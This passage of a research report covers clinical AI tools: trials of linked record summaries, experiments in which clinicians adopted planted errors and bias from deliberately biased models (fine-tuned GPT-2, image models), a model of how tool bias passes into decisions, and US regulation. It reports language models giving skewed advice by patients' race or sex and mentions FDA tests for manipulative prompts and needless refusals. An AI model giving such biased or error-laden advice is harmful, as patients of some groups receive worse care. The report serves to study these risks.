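After the study, NYU Langone linked every fact in the summaries to the clinical note it came from. The hospital has announced a randomised trial of the whole tool, which will measure the quality of notes and the time clinicians spend on them. No published result yet shows whether the links help residents catch more errors.

Duke Health has tested a tool with the same feature, called Scout, which answers questions about a patient's record and attaches a link and the relevant passage to each claim. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 clinicians and other staff each complete ten realistic tasks, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists. Participants did five tasks with Scout and five with the record alone, in random order, and the researchers asked them to verify what Scout produced.

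| Outcome | Record alone | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 9.7 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Perceived workload, 0 to 100 (lower is better) | 32.8 | 24.1 |
| Rating of own performance, 0 to 100 (lower is better) | 20.1 | 24.9 |

Senior physicians scored the finished work from 0 to 10 without knowing how the participants had produced it. Work done with Scout scored 0.84 points higher for completeness. For accuracy and relevance, the trial ruled out a loss of more than half a point. Participants still felt they had performed slightly worse with Scout, perhaps because they had not found the facts themselves. A little such doubt may be useful if it leads people to check.

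The trial shows that staff can work faster with a linked summary without a measurable loss of quality, but not how much the links contributed, because nobody used a version of Scout without them.

Links can also make an outdated claim look correct. When the researchers checked all 187 claims in five of Scout's outputs by hand, they found six without proper support, two of which were true but lacked the right link. One type of error was reporting information from an old note that a newer note contradicted. A clinician who follows the link for such a claim finds a real passage that appears to confirm it. Scout's links, like those in the Stanford drafts, also can't show what the output left out.

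### Training, warnings and traffic lights

The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about language models, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores, so training of that length is not enough by itself to prevent this. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limitations and then worked on a case with a chatbot. Their accuracy rose with the AI's help, but this study also doesn't show what the training added.

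A short warning has better experimental support, though not among clinicians. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students pretended to be doctors and classified tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease. Students warned about the AI's errors adopted less of its bias. However, all the students could check the AI at a glance, because they had to judge which of two colours covered more of a picture, and a nurse can't check a triage suggestion so easily.

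Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

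This is the most direct evidence that a change to the interface can limit the damage from wrong advice, although the true benefit could be quite small. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light may also have helped mainly by showing physicians which recommendations were wrong, rather than by making them more careful in general.

The three rating models did not produce the planted errors, so they could detect them. Training-data bias may be harder for them to detect. If all three had learned from similar text that a young woman's chest pain is less urgent than a man's, they could approve the biased recommendation, and the physician would see a green light.

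## Whether biased output makes clinicians' decisions more unequal

Care may not become more unequal even when clinicians over-rely on a biased model. Clinicians may catch more of the model's errors about one group than about another, or they may have been more biased before they had the model. Few experiments have measured whether biased output makes clinicians' decisions more unequal, and none seems to have given clinicians advice that came from a current language model and differed by patients' race or sex.

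### From the tool's errors to the clinician's

For any group of patients, the clinician's final error rate is

final error = e × d + (1 − e) × u

Here e is the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, d is the chance that the clinician ends up wrong when the tool is wrong, and u is the chance that the clinician ends up wrong when the tool is right. The formula holds for any tool, because each suggestion is either right or wrong.

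Suppose a triage tool is wrong for 12% of women and 8% of men. For both sexes, clinicians end up wrong in 60% of cases when the tool is wrong and in 5% when it is right. The final error rates are

women: 0.12 × 0.60 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 11.6%

men: 0.08 × 0.60 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 9.4%

The tool's gap of 4 points becomes a gap of 2.2 points in the clinicians' decisions. Whenever d and u are the same for both groups, the gap in decisions is the tool's gap multiplied by d − u, which is 0.55 here.

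But d may differ between groups. Clinicians may miss more errors about women because those errors match their own assumptions, or fewer because they know that tools sometimes under-triage women and check more carefully. The table keeps the other numbers the same and changes only d for women:

| d for women | d for men | Final error, women | Final error, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 11.6% | 9.4% | 2.2 points |
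| 80% | 60% | 14.0% | 9.4% | 4.6 points |
| 40% | 60% | 9.2% | 9.4% | −0.2 points |

In the second row, the gap is wider than the tool's own. In the third, it has closed.

Differences in u can matter even more than differences in d, because a good tool is right far more often than it is wrong. Raising u for women from 5% to 8% adds 2.6 percentage points to their final error rate, slightly more than raising d from 60% to 80% does.

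Whether the tool makes care more unequal also depends on how often clinicians would be wrong without it. If they would be wrong for 16% of women and 12% of men, the biased tool in the first row narrows the gap from 4 percentage points to 2.2. If they would be wrong for 12% of each, the same tool reduces errors for both sexes but creates a gap between them.

The formula gives all errors equal weight. If most errors about women are under-triage and most errors about men are over-triage, women are worse off even when the two error rates are equal.

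### Chest pain and GPT-4

One trial varied the patient's race and sex while physicians took advice from a language model. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with a possible heart problem. The patient, who was retired and overweight, had felt oddly tired and short of breath after a walk that morning but now felt fine. Half of the physicians saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both reading the same script. The physicians did not know that there were two versions of the video.

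They also saw a recording of the heart's electrical activity (an ECG) and answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment. After answering each of the first two, they read a response GPT-4 had generated in advance. For the other two, they could ask ChatGPT their own questions. They could then change each answer.

The triage question was the hardest. The correct answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to an emergency department, but only 12% of physicians in each group initially chose it. Most of the others wanted a stress test within two or three days, and about a quarter would have asked the patient to return in a week. Much of the later improvement came from this question.

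| Patient in the video | Score before GPT-4 | Score after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Scores rose by about 18 points in both groups, and the small difference between the two gains was not statistically significant (p = 0.88). Goh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 improved accuracy without adding bias.

The gap before the advice is harder to explain. An earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers, but here physicians did better with the Black woman. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching, or that this kind of bias doesn't appear consistently. Whatever its cause, the gap hardly changed after the advice, because both groups gained about equally.

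With 50 physicians, the trial could detect only a fairly large effect. Its reported difference and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 percentage points in either direction. GPT-4's advice on this case therefore probably didn't help one group by 10 points more than the other, but a difference of 2 or 4 points is quite possible. The trial also varied race and sex together, so a bias by race could have cancelled out an opposite bias by sex. It tested only one case, so its results may not hold for other complaints.

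A more basic limit is that GPT-4 was not biased in this trial. Both groups read the same prepared responses, and the researchers found that GPT-4 suggested similar answers when they varied the patient's stated race or sex. Its triage advice was also correct, so the physicians had no wrong triage suggestion to reject. In terms of the formula, e did not differ between the groups, and the triage question tested only u. The result is encouraging for accurate, unbiased advice, but it does not show how physicians respond to biased advice. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a review that discusses the trial, describes AI's role in reducing physicians' bias as uncertain.

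### Skin disease and an even-handed image model

A larger experiment shows that a tool can widen a gap in physicians' accuracy between two groups of patients even when the tool is equally accurate for both. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) had 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Without the tool's help, both kinds of physician were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

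The researchers then offered suggestions from an image-recognition model that was right 47% of the time, with very similar accuracy across skin tones. With these suggestions, primary care physicians' first-choice diagnoses for the study's eight main diseases were correct 22% of the time, up from 13%. But the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin widened by 5 points (p = 0.008). The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists.

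The wider gap came mainly from correct suggestions, which seem to have helped primary care physicians less when the patient had dark skin. Wrong suggestions probably weren't the cause, because when the model was wrong, physicians replaced a correct first choice with its suggestion less than 2% of the time. Groh and colleagues think primary care physicians may not know which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. In the formula, this is a difference in u.

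An audit of the model alone would have found it fair. Something similar could happen with text if a physician who knows less about heart disease in women rejects a correct warning about a woman more readily than one about a man. None of the experiments described here tests this directly.

### An instruction or a flag

Two older experiments did use deliberately biased tools. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise in 2021. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, they had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each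 man was Black or white, and whether the summary described him as Muslim or did not mention religion.

Some participants had no AI advice. The rest saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model, which the researchers had fine-tuned into two versions. The biased version was much more likely to suggest calling the police for Black or Muslim men. Training on 2,000 short sentences was enough to produce this bias. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model suggested medical help, participants in the flag groups saw no flag.

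The table shows how race and religion changed clinicians' odds of calling the police, with 95% confidence intervals. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Advice | Black men, compared with white men | Muslim men, compared with men whose religion was not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) |
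| Unbiased flag | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |

If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, odds 1.54 times as high would mean calling the police for about 40% of Black men in the same situation. Clinicians showed no significant bias without advice, so the tool seems to have created the difference. The biased instructions had similar effects on people without clinical expertise (odds ratios of 1.55 and 1.72).

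Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgement. For Black men, the table supports this only weakly, because the interval for the biased flag also includes 1.54. How closely clinicians followed the advice is better evidence. A biased instruction to call the police nearly tripled the odds that they would (odds ratio 2.82), while a biased flag had no clear effect (0.87).

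Clinicians also followed the unbiased model less closely when it used flags (1.57) than when it gave instructions (2.74), so a hospital that switches its tool from instructions to flags may lose some of the benefit of good advice. The biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, and Adam and colleagues think clinicians may have ignored its flags because there seemed to be too many. If so, a subtler bias might not make clinicians suspicious.

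*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that changing a patient's gender or the style of the text affected language models' treatment advice more than it affected people's. Clinicians may not correct such bias in a model, since those in the hotline experiment followed biased instructions even though they had shown no significant bias of their own.

A suggested triage level is closer to an instruction than to a flag. The triage aid that Levin and colleagues evaluated displays a recommended level and an explanation, but nurses can choose a different level. A summary looks more like a flag because it describes the patient without telling the reader what to do. But participants in the experiment could read the whole account of the call alongside the flag, while a busy clinician may read a summary instead of the record. The experiment is therefore not evidence that biased summaries are harmless.

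### Biased predictions with explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from biased predictions. In it, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused each patient's breathing failure. Each participant assessed two cases without AI, then three with a standard model's predictions and three with a biased model's.

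According to the trial registration, which Syfrah reproduces, the biases were crude. One model always rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over, another always rated heart failure as likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third always rated COPD as likely when the researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray. None of the biases concerned race or sex.

About half of the participants also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that most affected the model's prediction. For the biased models, these maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

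| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps' benefit was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice that the model was focusing on the wrong areas. The loss in accuracy with these models came mainly from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have, as expected when models overestimate the likelihood of disease.

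A hospital that used the first of these models would probably diagnose its oldest patients less accurately, while younger patients would benefit from ordinary predictions. Jenna Wiens, a co-author, points out in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that a model could learn a similar bias against women from records in which doctors had underdiagnosed them.

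Clinicians may spot a bad reason more easily in a language model's written explanation than in a heat map. But fluent wording could also mislead them, as it misled members of the public in the melanoma study.

### How far the older results carry over

Both experiments show that clinicians can adopt a tool's bias, but the planted biases were much stronger than most biases researchers have measured in current models. The skews in triage by sex were mostly a few percentage points. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on dental X-rays. The patient's stated race or sex changed some of each model's recommendations, but the largest effect was less than 6% of the distance between adjacent categories.

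Clinicians may pass on a larger share of a small bias than of a large one, because a small bias is harder to notice. The resulting gap in their decisions may therefore not be proportionally small. A nurse might notice that a tool diagnoses every elderly patient with pneumonia, but she is unlikely to notice that it under-triages 4 more women than men in every 100, especially if she never sees the same case with the sex changed.

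An experiment on hiring suggests that people follow biased advice even when the bias is moderate. Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants with simulated language models that favoured certain races. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that participants followed moderately biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. Without AI, they chose applicants from different groups at equal rates, according to *BiasLab* (2026). But hiring decisions often have no clear right answer, so people may follow advice about them more readily than a nurse would follow advice about a sick patient.

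Even less is known about what happens when people edit biased drafts. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of student essays, describes earlier evidence as sparse and mixed on whether a model's gender bias passes into people's own writing.

### The missing trial

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how clinicians act on summaries or triage suggestions from a current language model that are biased by race or sex. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, also lists equity among the main gaps in the evidence. Existing experiments each contain some of the necessary parts:

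| Experiment | Patient's group varied | Advice biased by group | Source of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, chest pain | Yes | No | GPT-4 |
| Adam and colleagues, crisis hotline | Yes | Yes | GPT-2 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, breathing failure | By age or weight | Yes | Image models |
| Qazi and colleagues, traffic-light warnings | No | No, but it contained planted errors | ChatGPT-5.1 |

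To answer this question, a trial would have emergency nurses triage realistic cases. Each case would have two versions that differed only in the patient's sex or race, and each nurse would see only one, so that the trial's purpose was not obvious. An expert panel would set the correct triage level for each case in advance. One group of nurses would work without AI, a second would see a model's real suggestions, and a third would see those suggestions edited to be the same for both versions of a case.

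Comparing the first two groups would show whether the tool makes triage more or less equal. Comparing the second and third would show how much of the change comes from the model's bias. The researchers would also report e, d and u for each patient group, and count under-triage and over-triage separately.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the chest-pain trial, which collected 200 initial answers. Suppose nurses without AI are wrong about 12% of women and 12% of men, and nurses with the tool are wrong about 11.6% of women and 9.4% of men. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 2.2-point gap, the first two groups would need to make about 26,000 decisions between them, or 40 decisions each from 650 nurses. This estimate assumes that every decision is independent. If they aren't, the number needed could be higher or lower.

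Researchers could reduce the cost by including more cases where the model's suggestion changes with the patient's sex. They could estimate d and u from those cases and a sample of ordinary ones, then combine the estimates with values of e from a separate audit. But the tool would still have to be right about as often as it is in practice. If it were wrong in a third of cases, nurses would soon stop trusting it, and the trial would underestimate d.

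A trial of summaries would need a different task, such as deciding which of several patients to see first. Participants should be able to open the full record, and the researchers should log whether they do. Giving deliberately biased advice about real patients would be unethical, but a hospital that already planned to introduce a tool could randomly choose which shifts use it first, then compare the gaps between patient groups on shifts with and without it.

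## Rules in the United States

In the United States, the rules for a clinical language model depend mainly on whether the software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence of safety and effectiveness before a company sells a medical device, but hospitals can start using other software without that review. Federal rules on discrimination and on information about decision-support tools can apply in either case.

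### Four legal criteria

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. The FDA explains how it interprets the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. To qualify, a software function must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
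2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The boundary between the first two criteria depends partly on how often someone takes a measurement. A single blood glucose result is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA also treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern when software uses them to detect that a patient is getting worse.

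The criteria apply to each function separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions, even if the same language model runs them all.

### A chart summariser and a triage aid

Suppose a hospital buys two tools. One summarises a patient's old notes before a clinic visit, and the other suggests an ESI level when a patient arrives in the emergency department. The FDA has not published a ruling on either invented tool, but its guidance points to these answers:

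| Criterion | Chart summariser | Triage aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met, if it uses notes and single test results | Met, if it uses vital signs taken once |
| 2. Uses medical information | Met | Met |
| 3. Supports judgement | Met, if it only informs the clinician | Probably not met, because it gives one specific level |
| 4. Basis open to review | Met, if the clinician has the sources and time to check them | Not met, because the decision is time-critical |
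| Likely status | Not a device | Device |

The FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries" among the functions that can meet the third criterion, which seems to cover a summariser, but its two examples are narrower than a language model's summary of a whole record. One recommends assessments to carry out before discharge, such as a pain assessment. The other collects possible care instructions and medication needs to help a clinician prepare discharge papers. A summariser could also count as a device if its maker intended it for urgent decisions or had it interpret scans.

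If the summariser is not a device, the FDA won't check whether it leaves out women's diagnoses more often than men's, as Gemma did in Rickman's study. The fourth criterion offers little protection against this kind of bias, because clinicians can't review a diagnosis that is missing from the summary.

The closest examples to a triage aid in the guidance are an alert for stroke or sepsis and an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. The FDA classes both as devices. A nurse using a triage aid can't know in advance that she has time to check its reasoning. The maker could object that many emergency patients have minor problems and can safely wait, but the nurse uses the tool to find out which patients those are.

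The FDA applies the same distinction to software for back pain. It does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that recommends a single course of care for patients with chronic low back pain, provided the software meets the other conditions. But it does intend to regulate software that does this for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment.

This exclusion doesn't apply to software that advises patients directly, because the third criterion covers only advice to health professionals. The FDA may still choose not to enforce device rules for some low-risk patient tools under other policies. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because classification depends on a product's intended use. A nurse may paste a case into an ordinary chatbot for help with triage, even though its maker never offered it for that purpose.

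### What it means to be a device

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. Most reached the market through the 510(k) pathway for moderate-risk devices, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.

Very few of these devices use generative AI. MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no device on the market used it in a regulated way. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for a narrow task under a clinician's supervision, and a fixed protocol, not the model, determines the treatment. A triage aid that let the model choose the triage level would rely on it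 much more.

### What changed from the 2022 guidance

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a clinician one specific recommendation instead of a list of options failed the third criterion and was therefore a device. It still fails in principle, but in January 2026 the FDA said it would exercise enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The product may legally be a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements. Examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms and past treatment, or estimates the risk of future heart problems. Software that predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours would not qualify.

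The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. In 2022, when deciding whether a tool merely supported clinicians' judgement, the FDA considered the risk that they would over-rely on it. It now considers that risk when deciding whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because clinicians have too little time to consider other information. Time-critical tools therefore remain devices, but the change makes it easier for companies to sell tools for slower decisions without FDA review.

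More time may not be enough, since physicians in the experiments described earlier followed wrong advice even when they had more than ten minutes per case. The fourth criterion also concerns what the software enables a clinician to do, not whether clinicians do it. If the language model in the tool for chronic back pain recommended less intensive care whenever the notes expressed doubt about the patient's pain, the FDA's policy could let the tool reach patients without the agency testing it for this bias.

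### Deregulation or clarification

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the January guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) describe the changes as more than minor and note that the FDA made them without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of that size.

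Other lawyers see more continuity. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA kept many existing policies and concludes that the guidance is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental.

Opinions of the new guidance differ partly because people disagree about whether the 2022 version followed the Cures Act. Senator Bill Cassidy argued in 2024 that it had departed unacceptably from the Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. People who share that view see the new version as restoring what Congress intended. The new guidance changes little for an emergency triage aid, but a company with a tool that gives a single recommendation for routine care may now avoid FDA review altogether.

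The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026), a letter sent in August, asks the FDA to make this flexibility permanent. Enforcement discretion is less secure than an exemption because the agency can later decide to enforce the rules.

### Information about the data

The FDA recommends that companies meet the fourth criterion by describing the data behind a tool well enough for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their own patients. The description could cover sex, ethnicity, diseases and the sites that supplied the data. Companies should also report the results of validation studies, including any groups for which performance is untested or varies widely. For each patient, the software should flag missing or unexpected information.

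This advice is not binding, and companies can meet the criterion in other ways. But software can count as a device if clinicians aren't given such information. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The clinician isn't told how the cases were distributed by site, ethnicity or breast density, which inputs the software used or which most influenced its suggestions. The FDA concludes that the software is a device because the clinician can't review the basis for its suggestions.

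A company that builds a tool on someone else's language model may be unable to describe the model's training data, because the leading developers don't publish them. It can still describe the patients on whom it tested the finished tool. Even full disclosure doesn't ensure that the tool has been tested for bias. A company could follow the advice by stating that it had never measured the tool's accuracy in Black women, and the clinician would then have to decide what to do.

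### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not policy or draft guidance, and the FDA takes no position in it on whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes. The paper leaves the January guidance on decision support unchanged, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out.

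The paper begins with a grid for judging risk. One axis measures how independently the software acts, from giving general information, through directing someone towards an action and acting under supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics gives these examples from the paper:

| | Less serious consequences | More serious consequences |
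|---|---|---|
| Gives information | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke |

A suggested triage level would probably rank high on consequences and count as directing an action, even though the nurse makes the final decision. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk. It would also count triage levels that are too high as errors, along with those that are too low, since sending everyone to the emergency department also does harm.

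For testing before sale, the FDA proposes an approach modelled on how medicine assesses doctors. A company would first run its product through benchmarks, chosen from ten elements according to the product's use and risk:

| Element | Examples of what the tests would cover |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Too little or too much escalation |
| Staying within its purpose | Manipulative prompts, needless refusals |
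| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions |
| Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Calculation | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Communication | Health literacy, coercive language, automation bias |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rephrased inputs, long conversations |
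| Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy levels |
| Acting through other software | Tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps |

Several of these elements match problems found in research on bias. Repeated runs would show how much a model's output varies by chance, and tests on outdated information could detect the use of discarded race-based formulas. Tests on dialect and literacy could detect bias that does not appear when a patient's race is simply stated. The FDA would also test the finished product as hospitals will use it, rather than the underlying model alone. This is sensible because the set-up seemed to matter so much in the pain audit.

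But a list of topics does not determine how much bias is acceptable. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't specify how much scrutiny each part of the grid would require. The FDA's paper gives no basis for deciding whether to pass a triage aid that under-triaged 4 more women than men in every 100.

The choice of comparison could also hide bias. For outputs with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". If ordinary clinicians undertreat one group's pain, a model that does the same could meet this standard. The FDA would allow another language model to judge the answers if it is suitably independent. Such judges would need checking against people, because the model judges in Liu and colleagues' study agreed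 poorly.

### Confirming performance with patients

After benchmarking, the company would confirm the results in one of five ways, listed here from least to most rigorous:

1. Run the software on past patients' data.
2. Use shadow deployment, in which it runs on live cases but its output is hidden from the people giving care.
3. Have it interact with actors trained to play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its output on real cases.
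5. Carry out a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

The FDA would not require a prospective study of every product. The choice of study method determines which kinds of bias can be measured. Past data and shadow deployment can show how often a tool is wrong for women and for men, but not whether clinicians accept more of its errors about one group, because no clinician acts on the output. Actors could deliver the same script as patients of different races or sexes, as they did in the chest-pain trial, but this would show how clinicians respond to the tool's output only if they used the tool during the test.

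### Less certainty before sale, more checking afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors the product more closely afterwards. The company might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for changes in performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly supports this trade and has lobbied for it since 2024. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells related services, but its argument has some merit because developers update language models often and a hospital's patients may differ from those in the original study.

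The trade would expose patients to any bias while the evidence accumulated. Small gaps between groups can take tens of thousands of decisions to detect, and a company that tracked only average accuracy would miss them. The trade would therefore protect patients from unequal treatment only if companies had to report results by group and act on them.

The maker of a product that relies on another company's model may not know that the model has changed. The FDA asks how product makers should detect such updates, and suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency. According to Innolitics, this could include the origin of the training data and benchmark results for different groups. These filings could give the FDA its first systematic view of the models' training data, though hospitals would not see them. The FDA acknowledges that developers have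 "limited incentive to disclose".

None of this is likely to take effect soon. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance only years later.

### Disagreements in the comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the idea of a risk grid but wants objective criteria and worked examples, so that two reviewers would place the same product in the same position. It also wants the FDA to decide whether software is a device before using the grid, and to keep the grid from becoming a new classification system.

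The Chamber objects to testing general "competency" as well. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, because a high overall score might imply abilities that the software lacks. Task-specific tests would suit bias testing, since a model can treat men and women alike on most complaints but not on chest pain. But they would miss any bias in tasks that the company left out.

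Device makers and doctors have disagreed about the FDA's powers since its advisory committee discussed generative AI in November 2024. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, argued that the agency could already regulate these products adequately, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated regulatory pathways, RAPS reported. In comments on AI devices more generally, AdvaMed also opposed universal rules for monitoring after sale, according to MedTech Dive. That position is hard to reconcile with the proposal to accept weaker evidence at the start and make up for it with monitoring.

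Another dispute is over who should answer for failures. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate the tools. The American Hospital Association had already asked the FDA to develop risk-based standards for evaluating tools after deployment, which would apply to vendors and developers.

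Neither the developer nor the hospital can manage a model's bias alone. The developer can run thousands of counterfactual tests and change the product, but it doesn't know how a particular hospital's staff write notes or respond to suggestions. The hospital has that information but usually can't inspect or retrain the model. The FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others, but has not yet proposed an answer.

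### Source information in record systems

The federal government also influences clinical software through the certification of electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but most hospitals need a certified system to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. Since January 2025, certified systems have had to give users information about the predictive decision-support tools that their makers supply, under a rule known as HTI-1 that the US health department completed in early 2024.

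The rule lists 31 items of source information. They include whether the tool uses race, sex or similar details as inputs, how well the training data represent different groups, what the developer did to make the tool fair, and how it performed in tests of accuracy and fairness. The rule covers tools that learn from data and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support decisions. A model that suggests a triage level fits this description, but it is less clear whether one that only writes summaries does.

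HTI-1 requires disclosure but doesn't set a passing score. A company may state that no information is available for some items, such as tests on data from outside the developer's own sources. The rule also doesn't require a company to obtain this information for every outside tool that a hospital connects to its record system.

In December 2025, the department proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would remove these source-information requirements as part of a wider cut to certification. Public comments closed in February 2026. The requirements remain in force until a final rule changes them, so a hospital negotiating a contract should check whether the department has finalised HTI-5. It can also write the same disclosures into the contract, which would protect it whatever the department decides.

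### The ban on discrimination

The most direct federal rule on biased tools applies to hospitals rather than developers. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, and almost every hospital does. A 2024 rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", including those that don't use AI and those the FDA doesn't regard as devices.

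Since May 2025, the rule has also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the rule's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity but left in place the duties concerning race, sex, age and disability.

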